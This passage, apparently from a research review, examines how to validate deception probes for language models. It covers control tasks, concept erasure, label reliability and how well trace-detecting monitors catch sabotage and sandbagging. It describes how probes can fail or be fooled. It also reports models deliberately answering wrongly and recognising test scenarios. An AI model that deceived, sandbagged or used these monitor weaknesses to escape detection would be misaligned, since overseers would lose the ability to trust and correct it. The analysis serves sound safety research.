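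Checking a probe against an artificial task predates deception probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a powerful probe could learn almost any labels, whatever the activations contained. Their control task for part-of-speech probes gives each word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the tags only by memorising which one goes with each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, and found that simple probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on the real task.

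*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is unlike language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one random tag, and the best strategy is memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new method that got 74% of the random tags right, about 20 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Even when labels are random, the activations may contain the information needed to predict them.

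Control tasks, which Barez and colleagues still present as a standard check in 2026, test for memorisation. They can't rule out that a probe detects a trace, because a trace is a real and often prominent feature of the activations. A probe that detected only which adapter was running would have high selectivity, since it would easily beat a control with shuffled labels.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a variant better suited to testing for traces. Its probes predict whether activations taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model when it answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control,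 by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen2.5 7B.

For a deception probe, researchers could shuffle the labels among responses to the same instruction. A probe that detected only the instruction would score 0.926 on the 1,000 instructed responses both before and after shuffling, so its selectivity would be zero. A perfect deception detector would score 1.0 on the original labels, only 0.074 higher, because the instruction already predicts most of them. Computing a separate AUROC for each instruction would distinguish the two probes much more clearly.

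### Erasing the intervention

Another option is to remove the intervention's effect from the activations before training the probe. *LEACE* (2023) describes a widely used method of this kind. One version assumes that researchers know which examples received the intervention. If x is an example's activations, and z is 1 with the intervention and 0 without it, the formula reduces to

x′ = x − (mean₁ − mean₀)(z − p)

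where mean₁ and mean₀ are the average activations with and without the intervention, and p is the share of examples that received it. This is the smallest change that makes the two averages equal.

Whether the property survives depends on how closely it follows the intervention. With equal numbers of examples in all four cells of the invented table, the average scores with and without the intervention differ by 2.0. The formula then removes exactly the trace and leaves the 0.4 that deception adds. If every reply after the intervention is deceptive and every other reply is honest, the averages differ by 2.4 and the formula removes everything. In general, the difference that remains between the average deceptive and the average honest reply is

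0.4 × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between intervention and deception. In the 1,000 instructed responses, r is 0.85, so only 0.11 of the 0.4 remains. Within each instruction the full 0.4 is still there, but researchers could have measured that without erasing anything.

A monitor in use has no labels showing which conversations contain an intervention, so it needs the ordinary version of LEACE, which learns a fixed transformation from labelled data and applies it to every conversation. For a yes-or-no label, this removes one direction from the activations, along with any information about deception that lies along it.

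*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) describes similar damage in image generators, where erasing one object or style degraded others that were correlated with it or not orthogonal to it. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which LEACE reduces the entire representation to zero, although the factors worth keeping had only a small covariance with what was erased. That case erases many features at once, so trying to remove every conceivable trace is riskier than removing one.

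Erasure can also leave some of the trace behind. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that nonlinear classifiers may still recover an erased concept and that equal averages do not ensure an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if the scores are −1, −1 and 2 with the intervention and always 0 without it, both averages are 0, but the AUROC for detecting the intervention is 0.33.

The same paper considers erasing a concept separately within each group of the main task. A deception researcher would equalise the averages with and without the intervention, separately for lies and honest replies. In the invented table, these averages differ by exactly 2.0 in both groups, so this would remove the trace and keep the property, however strongly the two were correlated. The method requires examples in all four cells.

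### Deciding which replies are deceptive

All these methods depend on researchers knowing which replies are deceptive. Smith and colleagues consider the lack of reliable labels the main obstacle to progress on detecting strategic deception.

They compare the problem to judging whether an animal is being deceptive. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays, may be deceiving its owner or may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. One clue is whether it keeps whining when the owner clearly doubts it.

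Such tests work reasonably well for animals because observers know roughly what an animal wants and can infer what it believes from what it does. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so many combinations of the two could explain the same behaviour. A chat model also acts only by producing text, so it may never do anything that contradicts its words.

Smith and colleagues also found signs that models often don't take test scenarios seriously. They asked several Google models whether system prompts from MASK were likely to occur in real use, and the newer, larger models found most of them implausible compared with prompts from real applications. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write such a prompt, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They acknowledge that the first question is leading, and a model may not consider whether a scenario is real until someone asks.

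In another test, a user tells the model that the right answer to a virology question will help build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A benchmark that checks only the letter would label this as deception, but a model that meant to deceive would be unlikely to explain what it was doing.

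These labelling errors distort the four-cell comparison. If half of the replies labelled as deceptive after the intervention were role-play with no deception, their average score would be 2.2 instead of 2.4, and deception would appear to add 0.2, half its true effect. Smith and colleagues see some promise in studying agents that do realistic work, since an agent's actions can contradict what it says. But they expect apparent deception to be at least as hard to label there, because the behaviour has more possible explanations.

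### When a cell is empty

Better labels would not help if deception occurred only after an intervention, because the cell for deception alone would be empty. The other three cells would show that deception adds 0.4 when the intervention is present. That figure applies to deception without the intervention only if the two effects are additive, which cannot be checked without examples of deception alone.

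If the intervention also always produced deception, the cell for the intervention alone would be empty too, and researchers would have only two averages, 0 and 2.4. These averages would fit perfectly if the trace added 2.4 and deception added nothing, or the reverse. Researchers could not decide between these explanations by collecting more data of the same kind or using a better algorithm.

Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between two possible labels "perfect aliasing". He could separate the two labels by adding conversations with rivals, because the prompts in his game contain the truth, so labelling took no extra work. Nobody has labelled lies to add for a model that has learned to deceive on its own.

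The cell for deception alone may always be empty, since everything a model does results from some training. But researchers can find deception without the particular intervention that produced the probe's training examples. Luikham's uninstructed lies and the answer-key test of Hollinsworth and colleagues are examples. Each rules out certain traces, so the case for a probe has to rest on several such tests. Where no such cases exist, researchers can at best put bounds on the effect, as Coppock did in the study of election officials.

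### When detecting a trace is good enough

A monitor may be worth using even if it detects only a trace. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors: a detector would be one auditing tool among many, and it could respond to something that accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The "strong hope" is that detectors could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that it is at least 95% likely not to believe it has a certain goal. In favour of the weak hope, they note that even a perfect lie detector would miss a bad goal that a model pursued without being aware of it.

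Detecting a trace is enough if the trace also occurs in deployment. If a customer writes a system prompt that orders a model to mislead people, a probe that detects such orders will catch it. With the invented scores and an alarm threshold of 1.2, the probe flags 88% of deceptive replies after the intervention. Without the intervention, it flags only 21% of deceptive replies, close to the 12% of honest replies it flags by mistake. A model that became deceptive during ordinary training would probably resemble the cases without the intervention. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deceptive intent worry them and choose probes accordingly, but this works only if the probe detects the intent or the same instructions occur in deployment.

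Harmless conversations that contain the trace must also be rare, because at the same threshold the probe flags 79% of honest replies that follow the intervention. On a service where many people write stories about liars, most alarms could be false.

The consequences of acting on an alarm also matter. Reviewing a conversation again takes little effort, but Smith and colleagues argue that developers need evidence that a detector works before they pause a deployment because of it. For sandbagging, developers may not need a detector. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* recommends, as a precaution, the kind of training on correct answers that exposed Cedar.

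It also helps if people can check whether an alarm was right. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* considers probes reasonable for catching jailbreaks, where a reviewer can read the output, but not yet for internal deception, which the text alone may not reveal. It argues that developers who build a probe without understanding the model still need that understanding to validate the probe.

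Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend probes for any deployment of potentially risky models. At a 1% false-positive rate, one of their probes caught more of Qwen3.5-397B's sabotage steps than another model, Kimi K3, did by reading the transcripts, a difference of 25 to 28 percentage points. But Kimi K3 could not see the agent's system prompt or reasoning, while the probe read the activations of an agent that had been ordered to carry out the sabotage as a side task. Part of the probe's advantage may come from that order, which would be absent if an agent turned to sabotage on its own. Developers could estimate how much of the advantage depends on the order by deleting it from the transcripts, running them through the model again and scoring the new activations.
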